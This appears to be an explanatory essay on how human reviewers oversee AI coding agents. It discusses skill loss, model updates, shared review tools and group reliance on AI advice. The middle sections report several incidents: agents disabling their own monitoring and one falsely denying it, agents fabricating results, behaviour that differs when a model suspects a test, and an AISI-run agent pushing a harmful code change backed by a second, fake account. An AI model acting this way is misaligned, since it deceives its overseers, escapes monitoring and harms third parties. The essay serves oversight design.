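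The evidence on lost skill is less direct. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* summarises research in which more automation improved routine performance and often lowered workload, but reduced people's awareness and made them worse at recovering when the automation failed. Skill itself is rarely measured. In one exception, a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so another change during those months may explain the drop. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on self-reports and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays, neither of which measures how well people oversee an agent.

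A team, unlike one person, can lose skill when experienced members leave. On the Palau, plotters caught strange bearings because they had once taken bearings themselves. If agents do all the simple repairs, new reviewers never get practice doing them, and each retirement leaves the shift with fewer people who know how such repairs go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. For the night shift, this could mean repairing software by hand one afternoon a week, which the company would have to pay for with no immediate benefit.

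Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on a request at ten in the evening and eight seconds at four in the morning, she may be tired, or she may have learned to recognise harmless requests. Planted faults can distinguish the two. They acknowledge that timing people also has drawbacks, because managers may use the data to judge employees, who may then leave requests open to look careful.

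### The same agent after an update

Crews learn how their equipment behaves, and that behavior usually stays the same until someone replaces the equipment. On the John S. McCain, some of the sailors at the controls were used to a different system. People supervising an AI agent can face the same problem without changing posts, because the agent itself can change.

*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* describes how a new model version, different instructions, extra tools or stored memories can change what an agent does from one session to the next, sometimes without its users knowing. A reviewer who has learned that the payments agents always ask before deleting a file may find that they no longer do. If all eight reviewers learned to expect this from the old version, talking to one another won't correct the mistake.

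The instructions agents read can also go out of date. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, studied two research teams and their own use of shared files with agents. They conclude that access to the same information doesn't guarantee a shared basis for action, because a document can remain in place after its significance has changed. Suppose the freeze order ends at five, but the file announcing it stays in the folder the agents read. The people know the freeze is over, but the agents keep holding back their changes. The study was small and its framework is still untested, but the company can easily put an expiry time on every order and add the agents' current version to the handover list.

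### An agent's word about its own work

In October 2026, OpenAI published two cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) gives the company's account. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to stop the alerts. In the second case, an agent moving a program removed the program's monitor, then told the user it had not.

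The people involved had little reason to suspect anything. A security team that receives no alerts will normally think nothing has happened. In the second case, the agent gave the user a direct but false assurance. ABC News reports that OpenAI discovered this case on 6 October, while The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) gives that as the day it happened, so it isn't clear how long the false belief lasted. The Korea Times also reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI made the two cases public on 20 October.

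Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the reason, the denial was weak evidence. Suppose an agent removes the monitor in one of every 100 such jobs and denies it in half of those cases. If it always tells the truth about the other 99, its denial lowers the chance that the monitor is gone from 1% to about 0.5%. Reviewers would learn much more by sending the monitor a harmless event that should set it off.

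Agents can also hide ordinary failures. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which agents that met an obstacle reported unsupported results, substituted other sources for ones they couldn't reach, or made up files. Such a report makes the job look finished, so the reader has no reason to ask about the obstacle. A human colleague can do this too, but a lead who knows the colleague may notice hesitation, while an agent's false report can be as fluent as its true ones.

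On the Vincennes, investigators could compare the crew's memories with tapes the crew hadn't recorded. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that an agent may create or change the records investigators would normally use to check it. The company may want to read the agent's written reasoning as well as the list of changed files, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers and outside experts consider GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

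### When an agent suspects a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars produced cleaner exhaust in laboratory tests than on the road because engineers had programmed them to recognise the tests. An AI agent may also distinguish tests from real use, even if nobody programmed it to.

OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company acknowledges that such results have limits when a model is aware of being evaluated. Suppose a hypothetical agent breaks a rule in 5% of the jobs it thinks are real and 1% of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will break the rule in 1.8% of tests but 5% of real jobs.

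Suspicion might also make an agent less careful, if it treats real people as part of an exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this uncertainty in July 2026, while testing AI agents on cybersecurity challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the numbers don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

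In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project called myNetwork. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, recognised the danger and warned the project's maintainer. The agent defended its change and used a second account it had created to say that it had reviewed the change and supported it. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and two users seemed to disagree with him, so he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was harmful. The maintainer rejected the change.

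AISI's staff did not know about the unauthorised activity when it began on 25 July, and nobody had set up a monitor to watch the runs as they happened. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the proposed change, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

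Demir was in much the same position as the captain of the USS Sides, except that he had time to test the code. His two opponents were really one source, like the officers on the Vincennes who repeated one another's reports. But Demir was a bystander looking at a single suspicious change, and a reviewer overseeing 25 agents may not look as closely. AISI says that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

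It remains unclear what the agent believed was real. According to SC Media, its reasoning sometimes referred to the real world and sometimes to the test environment. In some runs, incorrect task instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve by the intended route, though AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour. For the night shift, it is safest to assume that a good record in the practice copy is only partial evidence and that reviewers also need to examine samples of real work.

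### One AI tool behind several reviewers

Demir used a Claude model to check code written by an agent that also ran on a Claude model. The check worked, and he had also run the code, but two models from the same family might miss the same problem. OpenAI's monitor raises a similar concern because it is an OpenAI model checking agents built on OpenAI's models.

Suppose all the reviewers on the night shift read changes through the same AI tool, and the tool's summary hides 10% of faults so well that nobody who relies on it can find them. Each reviewer independently catches 70% of the rest. With n reviewers, the share of faults that at least one of them catches is

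0.9 × (1 − 0.3ⁿ)

The second term approaches 1 as the company adds reviewers, but the total can never exceed 90%. If each reviewer instead has a separate tool that hides its own random 10%, each still catches 63% alone, but the total becomes 1 − 0.37ⁿ.

| Reviewers | Faults caught with one shared tool | Faults caught with separate tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 82% | 86% |
| 3 | 88% | 95% |
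| 5 | 90% | 99% |

Two reviewers with separate tools do nearly as well as three who share a tool, but only if the separate tools miss different faults. Products with different names may still run on the same model. It would be safer to have one reviewer read the changed code directly.

People don't always accept a tool's mistakes, so the ceiling may be less rigid in practice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants on judgments about tutoring. When an AI label was wrong, the online participants gave wrong answers 75.5% of the time. Experience helped the tutors, but they were still wrong 66% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the errors.

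A person and an AI working together can also perform worse than the better of the two would alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which this was the average result. This is a reason not to assume that adding a reviewer will improve decisions. But results varied widely between tasks, and a company can't use the average to decide whether a person should be able to stop an agent.

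### Groups that decide with AI advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Most experiments on either have tested people one at a time. Chiang, Lu and colleagues compared individuals with groups in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023). Participants estimated whether defendants would reoffend, with an AI model's prediction to help them. Groups relied on the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. But when groups overruled a wrong prediction, they were more confident in doing so than individuals were.

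Voting alone could produce part of this pattern. If three tutors in *AI Knows Best?* had voted, each with an independent 66% chance of being wrong when the AI was wrong, the majority would have been wrong in 73% of those cases. A majority of three online participants would have been wrong in 85%. Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency most members have, so it reduces errors only when most of them would resist a bad suggestion.

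If any one person could block the suggestion, as under the EU's rule for face matches, the wrong answer would pass only when all three tutors accepted it, which would happen in 29% of cases. But the rule would also block more of the correct suggestions.

An AI devil's advocate may help groups judge when to follow an AI model's advice. In a 2024 experiment, Chiang and colleagues tested four versions, varying whether the group could converse with the devil's advocate and whether it challenged the model's recommendation or the majority's opinion. The versions that challenged the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the model appropriately, without adding much to the workload people reported.

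Such a system may matter more to people with little power in the group. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested one with 48 people in 12 groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior member. Some juniors felt less alone in disagreeing, while seniors found the system less useful as the discussion went on. These reactions don't show whether the groups made better decisions. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a related system in which an AI brings minority views into the discussion. That might help a reviewer who is reluctant to contradict the lead.

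More AI-written text is not enough by itself. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people who received an AI-written analysis with a recommendation were not significantly more accurate than people who received only the recommendation, and they relied on the recommendation about as much. If the night shift tries an AI devil's advocate, it should run on a different model from the agents and have access to records the agents can't change. Otherwise, it may base good arguments on the same incomplete summary.

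### Better support or hard limits

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to keep people in charge but give them much better support. Their best argument is that nobody can list in advance every way a flexible agent might fail, so tests and fixed rules will always miss some cases that someone has to judge as they arise. In their view, current oversight fails largely because designers ask people for constant approvals and show them what is convenient for the agent. People would have a better chance of supervising well if they recorded a judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, took enforced breaks and answered for only a few important decisions.

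Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent acts and needs their authorisation as it goes. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because a tired reviewer may not read them. But their proposed remedies draw mainly on research about other kinds of automation and AI, and they call for studies to test them on agents. The remedies would also be a lot to ask of employers, who often buy agents to spend less on people.

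The opposing view, which TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports from security experts, is that companies should rely mainly on limits the agents can't exceed and on automatic checks. These experts expect companies to deploy agents by the thousands. A limit that keeps an agent away from card numbers works equally well at any hour, and it takes effect before the agent acts. *READY or Not* adds that compulsory human review can give false assurance when the reviewers can't do the checking. It proposes measuring how often the review succeeds before relying on it.

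AISI's incident supports both sides. The student and the maintainer stopped the harmful change, but AISI responded by tightening control over internet access and adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. It had allowed open internet access because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. Hard limits therefore also depend on people, though their work may be done before the shift begins.

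Automatic checks have their own weaknesses. In the October cases, agents weakened the systems monitoring them. OpenAI tells customers that its monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions. After earlier incidents, the company paused internal use of a new model and rebuilt its safety system to follow an agent's whole course of action. OpenAI says the rebuilt system can pause the agent and alert the user, who looks more closely and decides whether the agent should continue.

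For the night shift, this kind of combination seems better than either position alone. If fixed limits and automatic checks settle 80% of the 600 requests an hour, 120 remain, and the reviewers can spend two and a half minutes on each instead of 30 seconds. They could then open the list of changed files instead of reading only the agent's summary. But if the automatic checks wrongly approve 10% of harmful requests, the reviewers never see those requests, so the shift can't stop more than 90% of the harmful ones, however careful the reviewers are.

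The limits should be strictest for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a record or sending data outside the company. People can then concentrate on cases where the right answer depends on circumstances, such as whether an unusual refund is fair. They would also need to review a random sample of the requests that the checks had settled, to find errors and stay in practice. Someone on the day shift should be responsible for reviewing the limits each time the company changes the model, since a limit that suited the old agents may be too loose for the new ones.
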